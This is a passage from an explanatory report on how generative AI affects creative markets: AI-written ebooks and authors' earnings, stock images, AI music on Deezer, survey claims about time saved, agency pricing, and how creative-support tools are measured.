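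Chakrabarty and colleagues used a better test, comparing books at the same age. They added up each book's revenue from preorders and the first 90 days on sale, then compared 2023 releases with 2025 releases. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so low-earning AI books can't have caused the decline merely by lowering the average.

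Competition from AI books may explain why books without AI text earned less, though there could be other causes. Fantasy and horror, the genre group that AI reached last and least, was the exception: its books without AI text earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. That counts against a slump across the whole market, but a change in readers' tastes could also raise sales in one genre and lower them in others. The timing doesn't fit neatly with competition from AI either, because launch revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before falling in 2025. But if Reimers and Waldfogel are right that weaker authors are more likely to adopt AI, those who still write without it should be stronger on average than the group was before, which makes the fall in their earnings harder to dismiss.

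The sales shares give a rough upper limit on the damage from direct competition. If readers had bought the same number of copies in the second quarter of 2026 without the books that were more than 25% AI, and had spread those purchases evenly over the rest of the sample, the other books would have sold about a quarter more. The real loss is probably smaller, because some buyers would surely have watched television or picked an older novel instead, but a quarter of a writer's sales can determine whether they earn a living from writing.

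The loss may be larger where books share a subscription pool. Books without AI text led heavily AI-written ones in sales share by 8.5 percentage points less in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited (now Kindle+), which pays authors by pages read. But the comparison covers only a few genres, which differ in many other ways.

Of 824 authors who released a book with more than 25% AI text, fewer than half (311) published more books per month afterwards than before. Among the 385 who went on to release more such books, 287 did. Publishing more books gives an author more chances of a hit in an unpredictable market, but one book that many people want can still do better than many that few people want. The author name with the highest revenue from such books took in $1.7 million, before Amazon's share, from eight titles. The romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly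 released more than 200 novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. One AI-heavy novel in the sample sold 80,431 copies.

### Where the two studies disagree

Taken together, the studies don't fully support the conclusion that readers gained and authors lost. Both can happen at once, since a reader who switches to a book she likes slightly more gains a little, while the other book's author loses the whole sale. But if AI books had drawn many readers away from other books, the books without AI text should have collected fewer ratings, and Reimers and Waldfogel found little change.

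The results may differ because the studies cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include everything from cookbooks to test preparation, while Chakrabarty and colleagues cover only genre fiction, where readers go through many similar books and can easily replace one with another. Ratings projected to six years after release may also miss a fall in revenue during the first three months. Lower prices are an unlikely explanation, because revenue in the fiction sample grew faster than the number of copies sold, making the average copy about 22% more expensive. Dilution is probably real in some kinds of genre fiction and small or absent across ebooks as a whole, but nobody has yet run the same test on both.

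Neither study is an experiment, and both rely on Pangram, so they would share its mistakes. Its developers report that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. But a book counts as free of AI text only if Pangram flags nothing in it. If the same rate applied to each of 250 passages in a novel, about one human-written novel in ten would have at least one false flag and be counted as containing a little AI text. False flags would hardly affect the group of books with more than 25% AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel's previews cover only the opening pages, which an author may have written with special care. Neither method can detect AI use when a writer gets her plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself.

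Pen names can also hide very productive authors. Coral Hart used 21, so a study that identifies authors by the name on the cover would count Hart as 21 people with fairly ordinary output. Both studies also cover only Amazon's ebooks. Reimers and Waldfogel found no surge through 2024 in US copyright registrations or in ISBNs, the identification numbers that publishers buy. But Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count in which self-published titles with ISBNs rose by 38.7% in 2025, so the growth may no longer be confined to Amazon.

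Whether the books are any good is a separate question. Star ratings come closest to a reader's verdict, but they come only from people who chose the book, and someone who enjoys a vampire romance isn't rating it against *Middlemarch*. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge that "commercial success and cultural importance are not the same thing", though they think the lack of any effect at the top suggests a limit to what AI can do for the most ambitious writing. But they also define the top by popularity, so a fine novel with 300 readers would be unlikely to count.

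Chakrabarty and colleagues examined the prose indirectly. They looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five existing books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Among the 200 highest-earning books in each group, such expressions covered 41.6% of the words in AI-heavy books and 37.2% in books without AI text. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, they covered 19.1%. The measure can't show that anyone copied, and an unusual phrase isn't necessarily a good one. But the bestsellers without AI text were much closer to the AI-heavy ones than to the prize books, so popular genre fiction differed from prize-winning fiction even without AI.

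### Pictures and songs

The market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, provides a cleaner test. A large platform began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022 but still banned them in some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared the two kinds of market before and after the change, which makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from general trends. Prices were the same for all images throughout. The data covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

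In the markets that allowed AI, the number of new images per month rose by 78% and the number of active sellers by 88%. Total sales rose by 39%, but any given image became less likely to sell. The number of sellers who didn't use AI fell by 23%, and sales of their images dropped. Variety increased by 28% to 35%, depending on how Goldberg and Lam measured it. Quality, which they define as how well a picture should sell given its features, rose by about 2%, partly because the remaining sellers who didn't use AI were making more appealing pictures than before, which Goldberg and Lam think happened because the weaker ones had left.

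So buyers gained and many artists lost, as in the simple story about books. But artists without AI withdrew from the image market, whereas established book authors published more. This may be because a reader can follow a favourite novelist for decades, while a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car is unlikely to care who took it. In small niches, image production shifted almost entirely to AI. Artists without AI fared better in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need the subject's permission to use their likeness. Artists can work in several markets at once, which weakens the comparison. If some moved from the markets that admitted AI to those that didn't, the study would overstate the difference between them.

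In music, the gap between what people upload and what they play is wider still. Belfiore (2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*) reported in July that fully AI-generated tracks had passed half of the daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, for the first time. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, according to the company's announcement (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays to collect royalties. If that upper figure still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams.

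Those low streaming numbers aren't a fair measure of demand for AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, where many people find new music. The uploads are also all new, while the streams include decades of old favourites, and most new songs by people get few plays too. Deezer looked at more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found that nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). A single track is weak evidence of demand, and another service may have recommended it, but these listeners had kept it.

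## Who gets the hours that AI saves?

A self-published novelist who drafts faster can decide for herself whether to write more books, write better ones or take time off. Most designers and film editors have a manager or a client who wants a say in how they use the saved time. An agency can put the hours into better work, as sellers of AI usually promise, but it can also take on more jobs, promise earlier delivery, charge less, employ fewer people or let its designers go home earlier.

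### Seventeen hours a week

In March 2026, Adobe and the research firm Advanis surveyed more than 800 people in the US, about half of them creative professionals and half marketers. According to Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026), 94% of the creative professionals said they produce work faster with AI, up from 88% the previous August. On average, they thought it saved them 17 hours a week.

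They also reported spending 19 hours a week using AI tools. If all the savings came from those hours, they were finishing in 19 hours what used to take 36. Someone who still worked a 40-hour week would finish what used to take 57 hours, about 43% more work than before. But 83% of the marketers said demand for content had at least doubled in two years. If a designer's weekly workload doubled from 40 hours to 80 at the old speed, she would still leave 23 of those 80 hours of work undone.

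Adobe says creative professionals use the saved time to make more assets, respond to requests sooner and try more versions. Slides for Adobe's webinar *Behind the Workflows Defining the Next Era of Creative Work* (2026) add that 83% use it "to be more productive". In the survey, 31% said AI lets them work fewer hours. The two figures total more than 100%, so some people must be doing both. Being more productive could mean making forty ads instead of twenty, or making twenty with more thought. Trying more versions sounds closest to development time, but nearly half of the creative professionals said they use several AI models to make variants of one asset to test on customers, which has more to do with market appeal.

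Of the marketers, 82% also said campaigns now take less time from start to finish than they did two years earlier, and 72% of the creative professionals worried that timelines would become impossibly fast. Just over half (51%) had used AI-generated content without making any final edits. That figure covers both resized banners, where skipping the edits may be fine, and brands' main advertisements, where it may be a bad idea.

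Adobe's figure of 17 hours is based on people's own estimates, and Adobe sells these tools. When researchers timed literary translators, the time saved ranged from nothing, on average, for the Vonnegut story to about 45% for the Atwood novel. No comparable study has timed designers through a whole working week, but independent surveys of other workers report much smaller savings than Adobe does.

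*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The average creative professional in Adobe's survey would fall well within this group. Designers probably use AI more than nurses or drivers, so both surveys could be right. Still, even among people who use AI for work at least monthly, only about one in five reported saving eight hours.

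In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at South Korea's central bank, found even smaller savings. They surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 and asked about one task at a time, which should make it harder to give a flattering round number. People who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half reported almost no change, and a small group reported saving over 20%. Adobe's figure of 17 hours is more than ten times the average, though the Korean survey isn't a direct test of it because it is older and covers every occupation.

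Some of the saved time also goes to checking and fixing AI output. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes research by Workday, a business software company, in which 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week but lost nearly 40% of that time to rework. If that share applied to Adobe's 17 hours, about ten would be left. A designer who publishes AI images without editing them keeps more of the saved time but leaves viewers to deal with the mistakes.

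### More work or a longer lunch

Suh and Oh asked the same workers how much they produced compared with before they had AI. If people were turning saved time into output, those who saved the most should have reported the largest increases. The correlation between time saved and increase in output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during working hours.

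That is plausible, but a correlation near zero has other explanations. People find it hard to estimate their own output, and their errors would hide a real link. If an illustrator spends an hour less on colouring and uses it to rethink the composition, that hour could also count as time saved without increasing the number of pictures.

Some people are taking the time back. Royle, in *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, reports on research by the video-call company Zoom, in which workers used AI to save about 30 minutes a day and spent some of it on errands and exercise. If AI is giving people leisure, they seem to be taking it informally, since there is little sign that official working hours have fallen. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares US occupations where AI's reach grew with similar ones where it grew less. Average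 weekly hours rose by about 12 minutes in the first group because fewer people worked part-time, not because individual workers' hours got longer.

Employers often expect more from workers who use AI. In a poll for the time-tracking company Hubstaff, reported in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it. Only 26% said they put saved time into extra work, so expectations seem to have risen for some people who hadn't chosen to take on more.

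Producing more work can use up most of the time AI saves. According to an account on Think with Google, Verizon's first promotional campaign made with Google's video model, a set of 15 videos, took 70% less time than usual. Verizon then planned to use AI throughout its holiday campaigns and triple the number of assets. If each asset takes 30% of the hours it used to and there are three times as many, the total is 90% of the original. The 70% probably refers to elapsed time rather than hours of labour, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the people making the videos would get back about a tenth of their time.

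Few agencies say they have used the savings to cut staff. Productive's *Agencies in the AI Era 2.0*, a March 2026 survey of 174 agencies and consultancies that use the company's management software, found that only 3% had made significant cuts. Several said they were hiring more slowly because AI was doing work that a new junior or a contractor would have done. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, but Adobe had to change its data source between the two counts, so the small rise is weak evidence of growth.

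### Unchanged prices

D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* found that 70% of agencies had not changed what they charge although AI had made the work faster, and concluded that "the efficiency gain has transferred to clients." D&AD, a non-profit that runs well-known design and advertising awards, published the report in August 2026 with sponsorship from Shutterstock Studios. It is based on conversations with 197 creative leaders and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. The conversations took 82 hours in total, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, or about 25 minutes per person.

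The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. A plumber who charges the same for a boiler but installs it in half the time is better off. Whether the customer gains depends on which stayed the same, hourly rates or project fees, and D&AD's summary doesn't separate them.

Suppose an agency spends 240 hours on a campaign, 120 on development and 120 on execution. The agency charges $100 an hour, and each hour costs it $70 in wages and overheads. AI then cuts execution to 40 hours.

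| What happens | Client pays | Agency's profit | Development hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $24,000 | $7,200 | 120 |
| Same hourly rate, fewer hours | $16,000 | $4,800 | 120 |
| Same project fee, fewer hours | $24,000 | $12,800 | 120 |
| Same project fee, 80 hours of extra versions | $24,000 | $7,200 | 120 |
| Same project fee, 80 more hours of development | $24,000 | $7,200 | 200 |

If the hourly rate stays the same, D&AD is right, and the agency even loses a third of its profit. It could recover the loss by raising its rate to $115, and the client would still save $5,600. If the project fee stays the same, the agency keeps the whole gain unless the client asks for more work. The profit in that row also assumes that the agency finds other paying work for the 80 hours or stops paying for them. Salaried designers cost the same when idle, so their manager has a strong reason to fill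 the time. Jake Skoric of the Croatian studio Delta Reality said in *Agencies in the AI Era* (Maček, 2025) that AI had made its 3D design team three to four times as efficient. This left staff with fewer hours of client work and let the same team take on much more.

LBB traces hourly billing to the end of an older system, in which agencies earned a commission on the advertising space their clients bought. Hourly billing has a bad name because it penalises an agency for working quickly, but it also pays for thinking. In the example, an agency that moves the 80 saved hours into development earns $2,400 more than if it stopped early, provided the client agrees to pay for those hours. On a fixed fee, the same decision costs the agency $5,600.

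The evidence from real agencies is too mixed to support a single answer. *Value-Based Pricing Was Supposed to Save Us*, by Promethean Research, reports that 73% of digital agencies held their rates steady in 2025 and 22% raised them. If D&AD's respondents were also thinking of rates, clients would have gained wherever agencies bill by the hour. But many agencies combine hourly work with fixed bids and monthly retainers. Productive found in its first survey, in September 2025, that only 13% of agencies had lowered prices, although almost a third had been asked for an AI discount. A third said they were holding prices while AI raised their margins. By March 2026, 52% of the agencies that reported several benefits from AI were keeping or raising prices at better margins, though agencies that say AI is going well are likely to report better margins too.

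Clients don't seem to think they have benefited either. Digiday reports that clients of the large advertising groups say they aren't seeing cost savings. Yet Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity* finds that most agencies absorb the cost of AI, and that fewer than 10% earn money from generative AI as a line of business. Both can be true if the saved hours go into extra versions, earlier delivery and corrections, since the client's bill and the agency's profit then stay the same. Clients have most likely gained volume and speed, which they may or may not have wanted.

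Clients give different answers about what they want from agencies' use of AI, depending on who surveys them. Forrester found that cost efficiency was the AI benefit marketers most often requested from agencies (71%), well ahead of marketing performance (49%). In the WFA's *Future of Agency Remuneration*, a survey by an international federation of advertisers, 58% of brands expected to pay less where agencies use AI, although 61% expected fees as a whole to rise. Agency Management Institute's *Agency Core 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) describes 400 client-side decision-makers as wanting better thinking rather than lower fees, but the institute advises agency owners, who have an interest in that finding. The London post-production company POD LDN lets clients choose where it can. Its founder told the agency trade body in IPA's *The new agency-client contract* that it gives them a traditional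 quote, a hybrid one and a fully AI one, and explains the trade-offs.

### Two agencies and a deadline

An agency that wants to spend its saved hours on development still has to win the job first. Suppose two agencies compete for ten similar campaigns a year. At each agency, one person used to spend three weeks developing a campaign and three weeks executing it. AI has cut execution to one week, so either agency can now promise delivery in four weeks and keep all its development time, or promise two weeks and keep only one week for development. Each wins five campaigns if they promise the same date, but if one promises an earlier date, it wins eight.

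What happens to the saved hours depends heavily on how the agency charges. Suppose it would earn $16,000 for the four-week version under any of the three kinds of fee, and an hour still costs it $70. If the job takes two weeks, the hourly fee falls to $8,000 and the fixed fee stays at $16,000. The value-based fee is a tenth of the extra profit the campaign brings the client. That profit is $160,000 after three weeks of thought and $100,000 after one, so the fee is $16,000 or $10,000.

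| Fee | Both promise four weeks | Only one promises two weeks | Both promise two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $24,000 each | Fast $19,200, slow $9,600 | $12,000 each |
| Fixed | $24,000 each | Fast $83,200, slow $9,600 | $52,000 each |
| Value-based | $24,000 each | Fast $35,200, slow $9,600 | $22,000 each |

On a value-based fee, each agency gains by promising two weeks, whatever the other does. Once both do, they split the campaigns evenly again, but each earns $2,000 less than at the start and each campaign loses two of its three weeks of development. The client also loses, because each campaign brings in $60,000 less before the fee. A fixed fee gives the agencies a much stronger incentive to promise two weeks, and they end up better off because they charge the same for half the hours. That probably wouldn't last, since a client who learned that the job takes 80 hours would push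 for a fee of around $8,000. By then, nobody would be offering three weeks of development.

Under an hourly fee, neither agency has a reason to speed up first, because the faster one wins more campaigns but bills only half as much for each. Once one agency has sped up, however, the other earns $12,000 if it follows and only $9,600 if it stays slow. If clients cared a little less about speed, and the faster agency won only seven campaigns in ten, the slower one would earn $14,400 and do better to keep taking three weeks.

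Agencies in this position are usually advised to charge value-based fees. D&AD says the most successful ones now charge for "the decision and IP, not the delivery", where IP (intellectual property) means the rights to the idea. In the example, a value-based fee would work as well as the hourly one if rushed campaigns brought the client $80,000 instead of $100,000. Such a fee fails when a campaign with one week of thought sells nearly as well as one with three, which may be true of quite a lot of advertising. Like a royalty, it also rewards market appeal rather than artistic quality.

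Agencies also find these fees hard to use. Promethean Research found that the share of digital agencies using them fell from 31% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, and that those still using them grew more slowly than the rest. These figures come from one survey round, and struggling agencies may have been the most likely to try the fees. But the difficulty fits the older problem of writing quality into a contract, since the client and the agency have to agree on a measurable result before work begins, and then on how much the agency contributed to it. Promethean Research adds that many agencies had been charging for strategy while mostly delivering execution, and that clients noticed once AI made execution cheap.

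There are signs of a race to work faster, although nobody has measured one directly. In Adobe's *How creative pros are using Generative AI to keep up* (2025), 76% of marketers reported shorter campaigns. Seven months later, the share had reached 82%. In Adobe's June 2026 research, a film director described having to produce pitches, or proposals to win a job, in two or three days. The chief marketing officer of Lloyds Banking Group told an event covered by the IPA that campaign cycles of six to eight weeks might give way to weekly launches.

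Some of this speed is useful. When a competitor launched a similar offer during Verizon's campaign, the team could respond straight away, and a brilliant answer a month later would have been worth less. But a client who doesn't need a fast response can easily stop agencies from competing on speed by giving them all the same deadline and judging them on the work.

### Does any of it reach development?

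Adobe's June research suggests that some of the time AI saves goes into developing creative work. Based on surveys and interviews, Adobe concludes that creative professionals spend less effort on first versions and finishing, and more on choosing between options, directing the work and dealing with clients. Choosing and directing are development in a fairly full sense, but dealing with clients may not be, if it means a two-hour call about a logo. One creative director described giving a client's brief to AI after the team had brainstormed its own ideas. If the AI produced any of the same ideas, the team started again. A team with a two-day deadline would struggle to find time for that.

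Agencies' stated priorities are less encouraging. Forrester found that 81% use generative AI to make their staff more productive, while 65% use it to improve the quality of their ideas. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users across all kinds of jobs spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort.

D&AD's award entries are a rare source of evidence about the finished work. In 2026, 27.6% of entries declared some use of AI, more than twice the share of the year before. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* reports that generative AI featured in 56.2% of the entries that declared AI, but in only 44.7% of the winners that declared it. An AI-declaring entry that used generative AI was therefore about 37% less likely to win than one that used only other kinds. Expert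 judges chose the winners, so winning is a closer measure of artistic quality than clicks or sales. But generative AI may be more common in crowded categories or at weaker agencies, and the comparison leaves out entries that declared no AI. The figures also don't measure how anyone spent the time they saved.

In the best-known study of how tight deadlines affect thinking, *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer studied 177 employees on 22 project teams at seven American companies. At the end of each working day, the employees rated how much time pressure they had felt and described something that had happened. The researchers searched more than 9,000 of these diary entries for signs of creative thinking, such as having an idea or making a discovery. People were 45% less likely to think creatively on the most pressured days than on other days,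 and they also thought less creatively for the next two days.

The employees generally didn't notice, and tended to rate themselves as more creative on days when they were under more pressure. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), nearly nine in ten creative professionals say generative AI has made their work better. They may be right, but the employees' ratings are a reason for caution, because people who are getting a lot done are not always good judges of how well they are thinking.

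Amabile, Hadley and Kramer also found that people under heavy pressure were sometimes creative, on days when they believed the urgency was real and could concentrate on one problem for hours without interruption. On more typical high-pressure days, people rushed between meetings and unrelated tasks and felt as if they were on a treadmill. Even people with plenty of time often worked on autopilot when they weren't encouraged to explore.

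A diary study can't prove that the pressure caused the difference, since a project that is going badly might produce both tight deadlines and few ideas. The drop on the following days makes that explanation a little less likely. The employees were developing products and technology for companies, so the results may apply better to an advertising agency than to a poet. For an agency, the exceptions may matter as much as the main finding. A designer with two weeks to work on one campaign without interruption could still do excellent work. But if the agency fills every hour AI saves with another client, she will have four campaigns, with calls for each, and will rarely get an uninterrupted afternoon.

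## What are AI creative tools designed and tested to do?

Even illustrators with time to spare rely on software that other people build. Its developers need a way to tell whether a new version is better than the last, and they tend to improve whatever they measure. Adobe's GenStudio, for instance, lets marketers compare pictures by how much they sold, but not by how good they are.

*Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) uses Microsoft Word to illustrate why speed can be a poor test of a creative tool. Timing a clerk who uses Word to produce 100 form letters is a fair test of the software, but timing a writer who uses it for a short story is nearly useless. *Process-Sensitive Creativity Support Tools*, a Berkeley dissertation, adds that many computer systems grew out of productivity software and industry, whose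 needs and values don't always suit creative work.

### What researchers measure

Researchers use the term "creativity support tool" for any system meant to help people do creative work, from a painting program to a chatbot that suggests plots. In *Beyond Productivity*, Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025) reviewed how researchers test these tools. They narrowed 1,241 computing papers from 2015 to 2024 down to 173 that evaluated a tool with users, and recorded what each study measured. Many studies appear in more than one row of the table.

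| What the study measured | Studies out of 173 |
|---|---|
| **Any aspect of the user's experience** | 155 |
| General ease of use | 101 |
| Time spent with the tool | 37 |
| **Any aspect of the result's quality** | 93 |
| Ratings by other people | 48 |
| Ratings by the person who made it | 34 |
| Number of ideas | 34 |
| **Any benefit to the user beyond the work itself** | 26 |
| Learning or creative ability | 13 |
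| Emotional well-being | 6 |
| Reflection on oneself | 6 |
| Confidence or sense of achievement | 5 |

The figures suggest that researchers neglect users' lasting gains more than they fixate on speed. Only about a fifth of the studies reported how long people spent with the tool. Some of these treated less time as more efficient, while others treated more time as a sign that people were engaged and thinking.

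Some studies measured output volume by counting ideas, and more did this than measured any benefit to the user. Variety matters too, but fewer studies measured it. Thirteen counted the categories the ideas fell into, and ten measured diversity in other ways, such as by comparing the ideas' meanings.

The middle group also uses the term "quality" loosely. It includes studies that judged how detailed a piece of writing was by counting its words, and others in which people rated only their own work. In a little over a quarter of the studies, someone other than the makers rated the result.

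The 26 studies of benefits to users are also less relevant to artists than they seem. Ten tested tools for children, and the learning they measured included facts about AI and subject vocabulary. Very few tested whether adults who draw or write got better at it. One of the longer studies followed young people from marginalised groups through two weeks of daily writing sessions and recorded their mood after each one. *Reflecting Human Values in XAI* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reports that the writing tools improved the participants' well-being.

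Convenience probably explains much of the neglect. A volunteer can fill in a questionnaire about a tool after an hour in the laboratory, but finding out whether she draws better takes months and a second test. The review by Cox and colleagues also leaves out tools whose output people don't go on to edit, such as one-click generators, which may be the most focused on speed. It doesn't cover software companies' private tests either.

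### A score out of 100

Fifty of the 173 studies used all or part of the Creativity Support Index, the questionnaire that Cherry and Latulipe developed. They modelled it on a NASA questionnaire about workload, which was originally for tasks such as flying a simulated aircraft. It covers six factors:

- Exploration: how easily the user could try out and keep track of different ideas
- Expressiveness: how creative and expressive she could be
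- Immersion: whether she became absorbed and forgot about the tool
- Enjoyment: whether she liked using it and would use it regularly
- Results Worth Effort: whether she was satisfied with the result and thought it repaid the work
- Collaboration: how easily she could work with other people

For each factor, the user rates her agreement with two statements from 0 to 10, which gives a factor score of up to 20. She then sees every possible pair of factors, 15 in all, and picks the one that matters more for the task she has just done. A factor's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5. If s is a factor's score and c is its weight, the index is

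Σ(c × s)/3,

where Σ adds up the six products. The weights always total 15, so perfect scores give 15 × 20/3, or 100. Cherry and Latulipe suggest reading the result like a school grade, with an A above 90 and an F below 50.

The weights can change which tool scores higher. In the invented example below, two illustrators agree on their ratings of a quick image tool and a slower one. One illustrator makes pictures for advertisements and cares most about getting results for her effort. The other is working on a personal project and cares most about expression.

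| Factor | Quick tool | Slower tool | Weight for the advertising job | Weight for the personal project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results Worth Effort | 17 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Exploration | 18 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Expressiveness | 12 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Enjoyment | 15 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Immersion | 10 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Collaboration | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The quick tool scores higher for the advertising job, 77.7 to 70.0, but the slower one scores higher for the personal project, 71.7 to 66.0, so the index doesn't always favor speed. It measures only the user's opinion at the end of a session. None of the 12 statements covers whether anyone else thinks the picture is good, or whether the illustrator learned anything while making it.

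Cherry and Latulipe also show how designers can use a tool's score to decide what to change. Sixteen novice writers used Google Docs to write a short story together and gave the software an average score of 87.7. Cherry and Latulipe then compare it with an imaginary rival that scores lower overall but higher on Results Worth Effort. From that difference, they infer that some steps in Google Docs may be tedious, and they suggest searching usage logs for actions that people keep repeating, so that designers can cut them.

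That is good advice for formatting, but a writer who deletes and retypes the same sentence six times leaves a similar record, and she may be doing the most important work of the day. Other scores lead to different advice. Cherry and Latulipe recommend better ways to keep and compare versions of a document when the Exploration score is low, and fewer interruptions when the Immersion score is low. Both changes would make it easier to spend time developing an idea.

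Recent AI tools have had mixed results on the index. In *Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (2025), 18 people gave an average score of 82 to a writing workspace with movable controls and 62 to an ordinary chat window. The workspace scored higher on all five factors tested. *Brief2Design* (2026) describes a graphic design tool that takes people through three stages, starting with what the client needs. Participants rated the stages favourably, but the added structure didn't raise the tool's score on the index. The tool scored 51, against 54 for a simpler version, a difference that could easily be chance.

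### Which jobs go to AI

Sellers often promise that AI will take over the dull parts of creative work and leave people the interesting ones. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (June 2026) provides a way to check this, using a survey of nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the US, the UK and Japan that covers six common tasks. The table's last column adds up the people who said AI does a substantial amount of the task and those who said AI performs it.

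| Task | Very enjoyable | Use AI for it | AI does a substantial amount or all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching references and styles | 41.8% | 85.8% | 45.2% |
| Brainstorming | 54.2% | 83.3% | 38.2% |
| Preparing final files | 35.9% | 73.5% | 38.6% |
| Revising after feedback | 27.4% | 66.8% | 32.3% |
| Organising files | 22.5% | 65.0% | 36.9% |
| Reviewing work with clients or colleagues | 40.9% | 56.4% | 27.1% |

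Going by the second column of figures, AI use appears to be the opposite of what was promised. People use AI most for research and brainstorming, the two tasks they enjoy most, and much less for organising files, which they enjoy least. Brainstorming is also the task they most often said needs a great deal of creativity.

Much of this pattern depends on the definition of "use", which includes AI that only helps with part of a task. An art director who asks a chatbot for one idea during a long brainstorm counts the same as one who hands over the whole job. Under the stricter definition in the last column, the gap between brainstorming and organising files shrinks from 18 percentage points to about one, with slightly more people saying that AI performs their file organisation (10.7%) than their brainstorming (10.1%). Research is still ahead, but AI no longer seems to be taking over the enjoyable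 tasks and leaving people the tedious ones.

The available tools probably matter as well. Anyone can type a request for ideas into a chatbot, but an AI system that organises a studio's files needs access to its folders, which may contain a client's unreleased products. In the survey, 28.1% of people were open to using AI to organise files but weren't doing so, compared with 12.3% for brainstorming, which suggests unmet demand for help with filing. Some people may also use software that sorts their photographs automatically without thinking of it as AI.

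The survey counts people rather than hours, so it doesn't measure how much tedious work AI has saved them. A designer who saved five minutes of brainstorming and five hours of resizing would be counted once for each task. Adobe also excluded people who weren't at all familiar with AI, which raises every figure for use. And people who enjoy a task may still want some help with it, just as many people who love cooking use cookbooks.

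Some people object, though, and many of them are young. Only 39% of American creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. One young person who was resisting it wrote, "I enjoy learning through mistakes, and AI often skips that process". Adobe itself concludes that creative people want help that goes "beyond helping people move faster" and extends to the stages where ideas form and craft develops.

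### One image generator, two interfaces

Tools for those stages don't necessarily need a different AI model. Suppose an illustrator has to design a cover for a novel about a lighthouse keeper's daughter. She types a description into a program and a minute later has 40 finished covers. She dismisses most of them with a click, asks for 40 more like the best one, and sends three to the publisher before lunch.

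Another program could use the same image generator differently. Before generating anything, it has the illustrator describe how the cover should make shoppers feel and which existing covers it mustn't resemble. She uploads a rough sketch, and the program flags that there is no room for the title and that the lighthouse draws attention away from the girl. After she redraws it, the program generates two finished versions, one close to her sketch and one that contradicts it, and has her write a sentence explaining which she would keep. She may have only one cover by lunchtime, but she has spent most of the morning developing it.

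The second program's questions might save time if the publisher would have rejected all three quick covers for looking like another lighthouse novel. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes an interface that draws out what people want from a picture. Its questionnaire includes the statement "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from the image". Testing software with that statement gives a team a reason to add good questions, which a team that counts images per minute has a reason to remove.

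Researchers call such deliberate pauses "friction." *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier examples. One is a proposed prompt that asks people whether an AI suggestion reflects what they meant. Another is a programming tool that makes users type out AI-generated code line by line before they can use it.

### The argument for slowing down

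Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026), in *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, argue that accepting, rejecting and reworking ideas helps designers work out their reasons as well as produce a finished design. If a program lets a designer reject an idea with a click, she may end up with many candidates and little sense of why any of them is right. She notices the problem in a meeting, where a sticky note or a generated image shows her colleagues what the idea is but not why it is there. If she can't tell them, they may drop it because another picture looks better.

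Koch and colleagues therefore suggest that AI could ask a designer why she is rejecting an idea before removing it from the screen, or wait for her to commit to a direction before generating anything. It could also show her patterns in what she has kept, or give her pieces of a picture to arrange instead of a complete picture. They want pauses that make people think rather than obstacles that only waste time, and they admit that nobody yet knows exactly how to separate the two.

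Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* that designers build judgment through the resistance of the material. Someone sketching a layout draws a line, sees that it doesn't work, and learns something about the problem. Over many sketches she gets better at telling which lines work. A generator gives her more options, but most of the small decisions in each one have already been made.

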